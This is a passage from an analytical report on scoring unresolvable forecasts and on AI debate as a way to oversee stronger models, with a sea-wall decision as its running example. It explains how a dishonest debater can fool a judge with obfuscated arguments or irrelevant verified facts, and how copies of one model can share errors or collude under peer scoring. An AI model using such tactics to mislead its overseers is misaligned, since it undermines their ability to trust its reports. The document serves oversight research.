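The baseline forecasts could later be checked against reported deaths. The two teams' combined median was 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the country reported just under 379,000. For 2021, their median was about 110,000, and the country had reported just under 317,000 by the end of September. The teams had agreed closely about policies but badly underestimated the pandemic. A forecaster who had expected 317,000 would very probably have lost money by saying so. The underestimates do not necessarily invalidate the ranking of policies, which depends on the differences between forecasts, but they cast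 doubt on the number of lives each policy would save.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of the 19 forecasters who answered said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes had not, and estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by about 15 per cent on average.

### Using a later, better-informed forecast

A developer can also score a forecast against one that someone makes later, with more information. This works because reasonable people don't expect new evidence to raise or lower their credence on average. Someone with a credence of 0.4 expects the later forecast to average 0.4, so if they will receive a Brier-style score against it, they can expect the best score by saying 0.4 today.

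Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, turn this idea into a market. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the previous forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with some small fixed probability, and the last forecast takes the place of the outcome. If the previous forecast was q′, the new one is q and the last one is r, the forecaster who moved the market from q′ to q earns

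$r \ln\frac{q}{q'} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-q'}$.

If Alice moves the forecast from 0.4 to 0.6 and the market closes at 0.7, she gains 0.16. If it closes at 0.3, she loses 0.16. A group that lazily repeats 0.4 gains nothing, because nobody has improved on the previous forecast. In this respect, the design is better than basic peer prediction, in which identical answers can score higher than honest ones.

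Because later forecasters can see Alice's forecast, she could exaggerate it to pull the final forecast towards hers. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore pay her by the formula only if enough people forecast after her, and give the last few forecasters a flat fee. Their theorem shows how many are enough. If every forecaster has one independent finding as strong as the glacier indicator, Alice can expect to shift the final forecast by at most 0.01 once 45 others have forecast after her. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the theorem gives only an upper limit on her influence.

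They prove that honesty is a stable strategy for everyone under five assumptions:

- Forecasters are rational and neutral about risk, and all know this about each other.
- They start from the same beliefs about how findings relate to the outcome.
- Different findings always lead to different credences.
- Once the outcome is fixed, one forecaster's finding says nothing about another's.
- Every finding is at least somewhat informative, and none is close to decisive.

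Apart from the last, these are standard assumptions in the theory of ordinary prediction markets, which also depend on forecasters' findings being independent given the outcome. But unlike an ordinary market, a self-resolving market does not eventually pay out on what happens, so traders who share a mistake do not lose money. People who disagree about the sea or about AI may also have started from different beliefs. Srinivasan and colleagues had not tested their market and called empirical tests the most important next step.

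They also mention that an organiser could put trusted forecasters at the end of the market. That would suit debate better than finding 45 independent experts. A developer might ask a forecaster to read a debate and state a probability, then score that probability against the judgment of a panel of engineers who spend three months on the same question. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty when the organiser checks only a random sample of answers, so the panel would need to examine only some of the questions. The panel's report would come too late for the spring vote, but in time to train the next forecasters.

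But training would also teach the forecaster the panel's errors. If the panel tends to overrate the chance of a fast rise by 0.1, a forecaster with a credence of 0.4 scores best by reporting 0.5. The first reciprocal scoring study comes closest to testing this arrangement, and its superforecasters were more accurate than the participants trying to match them.

### Checking whether a forecaster's answers fit together

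A judge can also compare a forecaster's answers with each other. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1 per cent of the vote at 40 per cent, and the chance of winning by at least 5 per cent at 50 per cent. The two figures can't both be right, because anyone who wins by 5 has also won by 1. A trader could sell the system a $1 contract on the larger margin for 50 cents and buy one on the smaller margin from it for 40 cents. The trader would make at least 10 cents whatever the result, because the contract on the smaller margin pays out whenever the other does.

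Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) use this guaranteed profit to measure inconsistency in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They ran ten kinds of check on forecasters built on eight language models, using questions from prediction markets and questions generated from news articles. They looked at whether the less consistent forecasters had worse Brier scores once the questions resolved. The table gives the correlations for three of the checks and for all ten combined. A value of 1 would mean that inconsistency and Brier score rose together perfectly.

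| Check | What must hold | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by the chance of B | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The check on conditional probabilities was a good guide to accuracy on both sets of questions, but some of the other checks were useless or misleading on one of them. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models may simply be more consistent and more accurate, and that they tested a limited selection of models. They also left out forecasters that did worse than a constant forecast of 50 per cent.

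Making a forecaster more consistent did not reliably make it more accurate in a test by Paleka and colleagues. Their system asked a model related questions and adjusted its answers to fit together better. The answers became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on others. Even a forecaster that always answers 50 per cent passes several of the checks perfectly.

Yuan and colleagues explain that simple corrections can fail because an inconsistency between forecasts does not show which one is wrong. The smallest change that makes the two election forecasts consistent sets both to 45 per cent. If the true chances are 50 per cent for the smaller margin and 40 per cent for the larger one, both forecasts improve. But if they are 40 and 30 per cent, the first forecast was already right and the correction makes it less accurate.

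Their own method uses the forecaster's reasoning. They trained a smaller model to read the probabilities and reasons that GPT-5.1, which could search the web, gave for a set of related questions, and to revise the forecasts together. On new questions, the Brier score improved by 9.3 per cent, from 0.152 to 0.138, and consistency violations fell by 82 to 90 per cent. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7 per cent. The smaller model's training also penalised inaccurate forecasts on questions that had already resolved, so the gain cannot be credited to consistency alone.

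Consistency checks suit a debate because the judge doesn't need to understand the sea to use them. Suppose Alice says the chance of a fast rise is 0.5. She also says that there is a 0.3 chance of heavy ice loss, and that the chance of a fast rise would be 0.6 if scientists saw it and 0.2 if they did not. Those three figures imply

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32,

which is just below the break-even probability of a third, whereas her 0.5 is well above it. The judge can ask which of the four numbers she will change, and why. This is the expected-evidence check, so the judge should treat the mismatch as a reason to question Alice further, and not as a measure of how good a forecaster she is. If Alice exaggerates all four numbers consistently, she will pass.

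### When everyone makes the same mistake

Scoring forecasters against each other rewards a shared mistake as much as a shared correct answer. The mathematical model that Karger and colleagues use to justify reciprocal scoring rules this out by assuming that each forecaster's information is unbiased and that errors are independent. If every forecaster relies on the same flawed ice model and one of them notices the flaw, that forecaster gets a worse score by correcting for it.

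AI systems make this worse because a developer can easily run many copies of one model. Suppose each copy's forecast typically misses the best available estimate by 0.2. If the errors were independent, the average of ten forecasts would typically miss by only 0.06, and two forecasts would typically differ by about 0.28. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the average would still miss by 0.18, but two forecasts would differ by only 0.13. The correlated copies would get better reciprocal scores, although the average of ten would be hardly more accurate than one forecast.

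Yuan and colleagues provide some evidence that a model's errors are not all shared between runs. When they ran the GPT-5.1 forecaster ten times on each question and averaged the results, its Brier score improved by 6.6 per cent. Averaging can't remove errors that all ten runs share. The experiment doesn't show how large those errors are, because even perfect probabilities would not bring the Brier score to zero.

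If Alice and Bob are copies of one model, the judge will never hear an objection that neither of them can think of, however they are scored. Rewarding them for matching each other's forecasts would make this worse by removing Bob's reason to attack Alice's. Most of these schemes also assume that people don't care how the organiser will use their answers. Lehmann distinguishes such people from those who want a particular decision, such as political advisers. Debaters are like the advisers, which is another reason to take the probability from separate forecasters.

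Debate can help those forecasters with the problem of private information. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams, so that the other team is likely to find whatever a forecaster has found. If each of 50 people independently has a 10 per cent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. With teams of 12, as in their second study, that chance is 28 per cent. But if two groups of forecasters read the same debate, and the article helps Bob's case, he will quote it and both groups will see it, so they can use it without worrying that the other group doesn't know about it.

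Defenders of these schemes can fairly reply that shared mistakes would also affect the verdicts of judges who weren't scored. Scoring against other judgments penalizes a forecaster who is right when everyone else is wrong, but it gives the others a reason to forecast carefully. That seems worthwhile when most forecasters would otherwise be careless, but not when they are already careful and wrong in the same way.

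Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce the damage, but have tested only some of them:

- **Choosing people with good records.** Karger and colleagues did this in their second study, and the forecasters still badly underestimated deaths in 2021.
- **Making collusion harder.** They also suggest keeping team membership anonymous, using more than two teams, and scoring people against randomly chosen members of other teams. Their second study used two teams and the median. Anonymity would not stop copies of one model from giving the same answer, since they can do so without communicating.
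- **Making honesty the best-paying strategy.** Some schemes achieve this in theory by having each person answer many questions. Versions of one such scheme slightly improved the data in a class where students graded each other and in a survey of online workers.
- **Using groups that are known to disagree.** Karger and colleagues describe a proposal to ask forecasters to predict what each of four schools of thought about China would say. For the sea wall, a developer could use different models and give them different evidence, although they would probably have learned from many of the same texts.
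- **Mixing in real outcomes.** Lehmann describes an experiment that combined outcome scores with peer scores, but its participants' forecasts were worse than random guessing, so it says little about the mixture. Yuan and colleagues had more success with AI by combining outcomes with consistency. All their test questions resolved within months.

When forecasters agree, a judge should ask what each one relied on. If ten forecasters say 0.45 after studying different evidence, the judge could reasonably narrow an initial range of 0.2 to 0.6. If all ten relied on the same ice model, the judge has learned what that model implies and should not narrow the range.

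## Letting the debate itself settle the claim

Outcomes, early indicators and other people's forecasts all come from outside the debate between Alice and Bob. Proponents of debate can reply that the judge needs none of them, because the council has to act on how likely the claim is given today's evidence, and even the outcome would not reveal that. The judge can look for bad reasoning before the vote, and Bob, who knows as much as Alice, has a strong incentive to point it out.

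Alice could expose Bob's misleading pair of conditional forecasts in this way without anyone waiting to see what the sea does. If every weak argument on either side gets a reply like that, the claim that survives should be the better-supported one. Courts rely on much the same reasoning, because juries seldom get later proof that a conviction was right.

For a debate to settle a claim, Bob must be able to find the flaw in a bad argument, and the judge must recognise the flaw once he points it out. Theorists have worked mostly on Bob's task.

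### Finding an error without reading the whole argument

Suppose Alice announces the result of a calculation with a million steps, and the judge has time to check only one. Alice states the intermediate result at the midpoint. If her final result is wrong, at least one half contains an error, and Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong. Alice then states the intermediate result at the midpoint of that half, and Bob picks again. After about twenty rounds, one step remains, and the judge checks it. If Alice's result is false and Bob always picks a half that contains an error, the judge will find an error in that step.

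Irving and colleagues proved their guarantee for debate using complexity theory, which studies how much time or memory a computer needs to solve a problem. They modelled the judge as a computer that can only do short calculations and the debaters as computers with unlimited power. With the debaters' help, such a judge can correctly decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe the judge could solve far fewer problems without debaters.

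Few policy questions are calculations, so the theory needs a substitute for the single step of a calculation. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) treats human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions with yes or no. In the paper's example, one AI system writes a large piece of software and another looks for faults in it. The second system objects to one function, the first defends it, and the dispute narrows to which version of a code library is in use. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the software.

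### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A real Bob does not have unlimited computing power, and he may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. Suppose Alice claims that a certain very large number is prime. A fast test shows both debaters that it is not, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob has to pick the range where she is wrong, and he can only guess. Alice then splits that range into ten, and Bob has to guess again. If only one of the ten ranges contains a factor each time, his chance of guessing correctly six times in a row is one in a million.

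In the sea-wall debate, Alice could rest her case on forty smaller claims about ice, ocean heat and snowfall. Bob might be confident that her conclusion is too alarming, because seas rose more slowly in comparable warm periods, and still be unable to say which of the forty is wrong. A judge who expects him to name one will side with Alice, who doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had arisen in experiments with debate.

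Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras had earlier proposed doubly-efficient debate as a way round the problem. Alice must write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge one at a time, so she can no longer hide a flaw inside a subclaim that nobody has worked through. An honest debater can then win with a feasible amount of computing, and the judge may have to answer only one question. But the debaters must do all the work. For the software, Alice would have to document every line in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

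Doubly-efficient debate limits how often the debaters must ask a person a question, and it assumes the person's answer is correct. Nobody has the argument Alice would need to use it on the sea-level claim. That argument would have to run all the way from tide-gauge readings to sea level at the end of the century, with each step small enough for a person's yes or no to count as the right answer.

### Making the critic state probabilities

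In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and Irving's group first published in 2025, Alice is the prover and can still split claims. Bob is now the estimator and only has to say how likely her claims are.

1. Alice answers the main question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
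2. Alice declares Bob's probability too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. A second random draw, from Bob's new probabilities, gives each subclaim an answer, and an agreed rule turns those answers into an answer for the claim. Alice gains if this differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she declared, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
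5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with that subclaim in place of the claim.
6. When the subclaims are small enough, the judge answers one directly, and Alice's last reward depends on how Bob's probability compares with the judge's answer.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses, and the stakes rise at each level.

Suppose Bob gives the claim that seas will rise fast a probability of 0.4. Alice declares this too low and offers three subclaims, at least two of which must be true for the claim to hold. If Bob carelessly gives each a probability of 0.6, independently of the others, they imply

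3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.65

for the claim, and Alice gains 0.25 on average, before the stakes are applied. Bob can avoid this by giving each subclaim about 0.43, which implies 0.4. Alice must then find a subclaim where 0.43 is wrong. If she knows that one is true, she picks it and declares his number too low, and she gains 0.57 when the judge agrees. If she doesn't know, and 0.43 is a fair estimate, no declaration earns her anything on average. Her reward therefore depends on whether she can tell Bob's probabilities from the truth.

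This protects Bob against obfuscated arguments without requiring him to find the flaw. Suppose Alice offers twenty subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 5 per cent chance of being false. The subclaim Alice picks will probably be true, so his probability is wrong by only 0.05. If she does the same at the next level, his error falls to 0.0025.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can expect a positive reward against any Bob if she knows the answers to her subclaims and her argument is stable in a sense defined below. They also prove that, for any strategy Alice adopts, some Bob with moderately more computing power can limit her average reward to an amount proportional to how often her original answers are right, plus a small margin.

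Both results have practical limits. The bound on Bob's computing contains a factor of about 1,500 when Alice splits each claim into three and more than 10 billion when she splits it into ten, so the guarantee is useful only for small splits. The proof also builds Bob by a procedure that nobody could run, because it requires the true answers at every step. It shows that a good enough Bob exists, but not that training would find him.

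### Arguments that depend on too many details

Stability means that small errors in the subclaims have only a limited effect on the conclusion. Suppose each subclaim receives a wrong answer with a probability of at most ε, in any combination. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

$P(\text{conclusion wrong}) \le \rho\,\epsilon$.

The lower ρ is, the more stable the argument. The first version, published in 2025, defined stability differently, which led to an error in the main theorem. The 2026 version corrects this by using each subclaim's overall chance of being wrong, rather than its chance of being wrong given the answers to other subclaims.

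If two-thirds of a large number of studies support a drug and the majority decides, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to reverse the conclusion, so ρ is 4. If the conclusion needs all 99 studies to be right, a single error would reverse it, so ρ is 99.

Stability matters only when Alice is honest, because a dishonest Alice loses on average even without it. If Alice is right but every argument she has is delicate, the protocol rejects her case, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe as erring on the side of safety. That makes sense for software, which can stay out of use until someone finds a better argument. For a sea wall, however, rejecting a correct but delicate case leaves the city exposed to flooding.

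Arguments about whether the credence exceeds a third will be most delicate when the evidence puts it close to a third, because a few wrong subclaims could then reverse the answer. But a wrong verdict there would cost the city little, since at a credence of 0.35 the wall gains it only 50 million on average. A delicate argument for a credence of 0.9 would be more serious, because a wrong verdict would cost the city much more.

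*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler game for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer for each. If Bob shows that her argument is more sensitive to errors than the rules allow, she loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with more weight on those that matter more, and the debate continues on that one until it reaches a question for the judge. If Alice is lying about a two-thirds majority of studies, at least a quarter of the studies she counts in her favour must be false, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a false one even if he doesn't know which they are.

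After d levels of splitting, a false claim loses with probability at least $1/\rho^d$, so the developer has to run the debate many times to be confident of catching it. The table shows roughly how many runs this takes with three levels and 99 studies at each level.

| What the conclusion needs | ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|
| A majority, when two-thirds of the studies support it | 4 | 64 |
| A majority, when 50 of the 99 support it | 50 | 125,000 |
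| All 99 studies | 99 | 970,299 |

The guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate. It holds for each question rather than on average over many, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can ask the judge far fewer than $\rho^d$ questions. They conclude that doing better would require dropping that assumption, which all earlier theoretical work on debate shares.

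### What the judge would conclude and what will happen

The black box also determines what these theorems guarantee about a forecast. Each theorem defines the right answer to the main claim as whatever follows from the judge's answers to the smallest questions, so the value of the guarantee depends on what those questions are.

| Smallest question | How the judge answers it | What the verdict reflects |
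|---|---|---|
| Did Alice quote the tide-gauge record correctly? | By looking it up | The fact |
| Do two of her studies use the same data? | By reading how researchers made them | The fact, unless the judge slips |
| Do past warm periods resemble this one closely enough to be a guide? | By weighing the evidence | The judge's considered opinion |
| Will seas rise fast this century? | By guessing | The judge's guess |

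Suppose the best use of today's evidence would give a fast sea-level rise a probability of 0.25. A judge who worked through every small question would reach 0.4, because accounts of collapsing ice impress them more than dull statistics do. An ideal debate would also produce 0.4, and the council would build a wall that the evidence does not justify. The theorems would still hold, because they guarantee only that the verdict matches what the judge would conclude, not that it matches the evidence or what will happen.

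Stability helps when each small answer is unlikely to be wrong. But with ρ at 4, the upper limit on the chance of a wrong conclusion reaches 100 per cent once ε, the chance that a small answer is wrong, is a quarter. A judge who trusts every study built on the same flawed ice model is sure to be wrong about all of them, so stability does not protect the council from this kind of error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues identify systematic errors in human input as a problem for later protocols to solve.

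A black box that returns yes or no is also poorly suited to forecasts. Suppose the judge puts the probability of a fast rise in sea level at 0.4. If asked whether seas will rise fast, the judge answers no, so Bob, the estimator, does best by giving the claim a probability near zero. If asked whether the chance is above a third, the judge answers yes, and Bob's best probability is near one. In both cases, Bob learns to predict the judge's reply. If the judge instead answered yes at random 40 per cent of the time, Bob's best probability would be 0.4, but that would only match the judge's own estimate.

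The estimator's role would suit forecasting well if outcomes were available, because a probability that an equally able opponent can't show to be too high or too low is about as good as a forecast can be. But someone has to supply the answer in the last round. If the judge does, Alice's search for errors finds where Bob has mispredicted the judge's answer.

Defenders of debate can answer that the council has nothing better to go on. Any verdict on an unresolved forecast is someone's conclusion, and a judge should reach a better one after two capable opponents have sifted the evidence. This is a good reply when the dispute depends on questions like those in the first two rows of the table. If Alice's 0.9 comes from counting the same data twice, a debate can bring it down without anyone having to guess how the century will go. The judge must still weigh the remaining evidence, and there the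 reply holds only if debate improves people's judgment, which has to be tested by experiment.

### Experiments with known answers

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues to the judge unopposed and defends the wrong answer half of the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people, most of them student debaters, to argue about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. The debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Judges chose correctly between two answers 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultancy. With GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, the figures were 78 per cent for debate and 80 per cent for consultancy, which was not a significant difference.

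The debaters revealed on average only 3.5 per cent of a story, so the judges were relying on more than the quotations. Advisers without an opponent quoted more per round, but their judges did worse. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim gains credibility when an informed opponent fails to refute it. This is the best evidence that argument can partly replace checking. But an opponent in that experiment could always answer a false claim with a genuine passage from the story, and no such record exists yet for claims about the year 2100.

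The researchers told judges to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. Debaters rated about one question in ten as wholly arguable, and on those a good judge had to guess the writer's opinion, even though the experiment had an answer key.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, replaced the human judges with AI models, most of them weaker than the debaters, on nine sets of questions that included mathematics, coding and science. Debate beat consultancy throughout. When the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, all but the weakest judge did better with debate than when they answered alone, though judges did better still when they read the article themselves. When debaters and judge had the same information, debate brought little or no gain over answering alone, and a judge as strong as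 the debaters did worse after reading a debate.

One benefit a judge can get from a policy debate, then, is access to evidence they have no time to read, which is valuable because the research on ice sheets is large. This does not suggest that the judge will be much better at weighing evidence they have already seen.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 people sceptical of those views on 121 factual claims about the disease. One copy of GPT-4o argued for each claim and another argued against it, both with sources to cite. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* covered 507 judgments by people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with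 a false belief about the topic. Neither experiment used judges with strong opinions. The table gives the percentage of right answers before and after each session.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| **Rahman and colleagues** | | |
| All judges | 63.2 to 70.1 | 61.4 to 60.0 |
| Judges with mainstream views | 64.2 to 71.1 | 63.4 to 55.9 |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0 to 69.0 | 59.3 to 64.3 |
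| ***Humans Correct Their Judgments*** | | |
| People judging alone | 41.3 to 57.6 | 51.3 to 48.8 |
| People voting in groups, with weighted votes | 45.8 to 65.3 | not given |

Debate moved both mainstream and sceptical judges towards the truth, which is encouraging for a council whose members already have views about climate change. Its advantage over consultancy was clear only for mainstream judges. For sceptics it was 4.7 points, which Rahman and colleagues treat as non-significant in their main text (p = 0.2), although a caption in the same paper gives p < 0.01. Having an opposing debater mattered most in keeping judges from being misled. Among mainstream judges, 22.9 per cent of consultancies turned a right answer into a wrong one, against 8.6 per cent of debates.

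The final accuracy was still modest. In the study of scientific developments, judges chose between two statements, so random guessing would have been right half of the time, and people judging alone reached 57.6 per cent. The researchers also asked some judges about a related question that the debate had not covered. Accuracy on that question rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but the change was too uncertain to count as evidence that the correction had spread to related questions.

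A council needs a probability as well as a verdict, and the COVID-19 results are less encouraging on probabilities. Judges' stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, where lower is better. Debate did clearly better than consultancy, but always saying 50 per cent would score 0.25. A judge who was right 70.1 per cent of the time and always said 70 per cent would score 0.21, slightly better than the judges did after debate. This may be partly because of how people read a 0-to-100 scale, since many reported confidence below 50 in an answer they had just chosen.

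Rahman and colleagues also removed the claims that matter most to this report by keeping only those that reliable sources could verify and that did not depend heavily on time. A forecast of how many people the next variant would infect would have met neither condition.

AI judges gave mixed results. Those that Rahman and colleagues prompted to imitate particular people were right 78.5 per cent of the time after debates, compared with 69.8 per cent for those without such a prompt. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 78.9, though the fall was not quite statistically significant. Adding more AI judges did not significantly improve a group's accuracy. When the members of a group were alike and discussed the answer, a minority that was right gave in to the majority more often than a minority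 that was wrong.

### When a judge can use an objection

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, give a more specific account of when debate works. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The researchers used five pairs of models to compare debate with a version in which the proposer argued alone for its solution. On a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of the pairs and made no detectable difference for the other two.

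In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge treated the critic's disagreement as one more opinion to summarise. Debate helped mainly by stopping judges from endorsing wrong solutions. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

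Because they had only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, and they leave open whether it extends to questions that no program can check. The sea-wall debate suggests it might not. A critic of a computer program can supply an input that makes the program fail, and the judge can trace what happens. The judge can also check an objection from Bob that Alice has counted a study twice. But if Bob objects that her ice model puts too much weight on a single mechanism, the judge can only decide whom to believe, as the judges in the unsuccessful pairs did. When nobody can check a claim, even a capable judge may therefore end up treating objections as testimony.

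### When the judge can check only some claims

Most policy debates mix claims that the judge can look up with claims that nobody can. In a small experiment described on an online forum in 2026, checking more facts led the judge to the wrong verdict more often. The experiment used page-long descriptions of three fictional continents and 106 questions about them, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of a language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) could see the descriptions and argued for opposite answers. The judge could not see them, but could ask another model whether the text supported a particular statement. The judge was either the same model as the debaters or a much smaller one, and the table shows how often the debater with the wrong answer won.

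| Questions the judge could ask | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

With 20 questions, the larger judge made no mistakes in 39 debates.

A reading of the debates that judges got right without checking but wrong with it showed two problems. Sometimes the checker rejected a broadly true statement because of a detail. In one case, the text stated that a penalty had been paid but not whether anyone had disputed it. The judge asked whether it had been paid "without dispute", and the checker's answer of no counted against the honest debater. At other times, the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, then trusted that debater on the rest. The smaller judge was especially prone to this.

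The experiment was small and informal, the models were old for 2026, and a more careful checker would have avoided some of the errors. The second mistake is still an obvious danger when the main claim is a forecast. Alice can fill her case with tide-gauge readings that the judge will confirm are exact. If those readings would look the same whether or not seas are going to rise fast, confirming them shows that Alice copies numbers accurately but should leave a credence of 0.4 unchanged. As with indicators, the judge should skip a check if no result would change the decision.

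### Debates about forecasts

Researchers could test directly whether debate improves forecasts by holding debates about questions that will soon resolve, recording the judge's credence, and scoring it when the answers are known. No published experiment with a judge appears to have done this. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* reviews earlier work on debates about reading passages, mathematics and subjective questions, but describes none about forecasts. All the evidence that debate helps judges comes from questions whose answers someone already had.

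Such an experiment would not be expensive. Suppose each question gets one debate and one consultancy, with different judges, and debate improves the Brier score by 0.02 more than consultancy does. If that difference varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.2, about 800 questions would give researchers an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The sessions run by Rahman and colleagues took about 11 minutes each, so the judges would need some 290 hours in all. The questions would have to resolve after the debaters' training data ends, or the debaters might remember the answers.

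Researchers would learn most if they also scored the credence the judge held before each session, and separated questions where the debaters found new evidence from those where they only argued about evidence the judge already had. The results of Kenton and colleagues suggest that debate would help more when the debaters find new evidence. Using AI judges would make the experiment even cheaper, but in the studies so far debate has helped them less reliably than it has helped human judges.

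## Whether accuracy on checkable questions carries over

Suppose researchers run that experiment and find that debate improves judges' forecasts. The experiment can only use questions that resolve fairly soon, because the researchers need the answers to score the forecasts. The council wants to know the sea level at the end of the century, so to rely on the result, it must also assume that what improves forecasts of next quarter's prices improves forecasts of sea level decades ahead.

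Most of the approaches so far assume, in some form, that accuracy on checkable questions carries over to questions that cannot be checked in time. For their second reciprocal scoring study, Karger and colleagues recruited people with good forecasting records, then asked them about policies for which their answers would never be scored against outcomes. A probe that detects exaggerated confidence is trained on resolved questions. A developer who penalises debaters for bad forecasts of construction prices hopes that they will also become more careful in their claims about ice sheets.

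The assumption can decide a case. Suppose that after hearing Alice and Bob the judge puts the chance of a fast rise at 0.25, and that a separate forecasting system with an excellent record on one-year questions puts it at 0.5. If the system's skill extends to the end of the century, the judge should adopt its 0.5. If it doesn't, the judge should keep 0.25. Write t for the probability that the skill extends that far. The judge's credence is then

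0.5t + 0.25(1 − t) = 0.25 + 0.25t,

which exceeds the break-even probability of a third when t is above a third. Two judges could agree about every tide gauge and still disagree about the wall, because they disagree about t.

A forecaster might predict well decades ahead but still be poor at estimating what the wall would change, or the reverse, so the judge needs separate evidence of each skill.

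### Forecasts that took 25 years to resolve

Accuracy is bound to fall as forecasts reach further ahead, but that alone would not make track records useless. The judge needs to know whether distant forecasts still beat a simple guess, and whether the people who are best at short-term questions are also best at long-term ones.

The best evidence about people comes from forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024), after the last of the 25-year questions had come due. Forecasters had estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether a border would move or a region would break away. Thirteen people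 took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The researchers counted those who had worked or written on the topic as experts.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| How often the event happened within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Experts' Brier score, all horizons | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' Brier score, all horizons | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Experts' forecasts above 50 per cent that proved wrong | 23% | 24% |
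| Other forecasters' forecasts above 50 per cent that proved wrong | 45% | 27% |
| Rise in Brier score per extra year of horizon | 0.002 | 0.005 |

On nuclear weapons, the experts clearly beat the other forecasters. They also did better than they would have by always forecasting the actual frequency of such events, which nobody in 1988 could have known. On borders, expertise made no detectable difference, and error grew two and a half times as fast with the forecast horizon as it did on nuclear weapons. Forecasters still showed some skill on borders at 25 years, with a Brier score of about 0.15, compared with 0.17 for always forecasting the actual frequency (lower is better).

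These results suggest that a short track record on a topic is some evidence of later accuracy on the same topic. Where experts had an edge in the early years, they kept it, and where they had none, their accuracy decayed faster. For forecasts about the sea, a judge could check whether ice specialists were more accurate than well-informed outsiders on five-year questions about ice. If they weren't, there is little reason to defer to them about the end of the century.

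The evidence is thin, however. Only three countries in the nuclear set changed status. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. The significance test treats 126 combinations of country, survey and horizon as separate observations, but the experts' success at spotting proliferation rests on those three countries. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they acknowledge that the questions were easy and the period calm. But the forecasters had about a minute per country and a scale that allowed nothing between 0 and 0.1, so more careful forecasts might have been more accurate.

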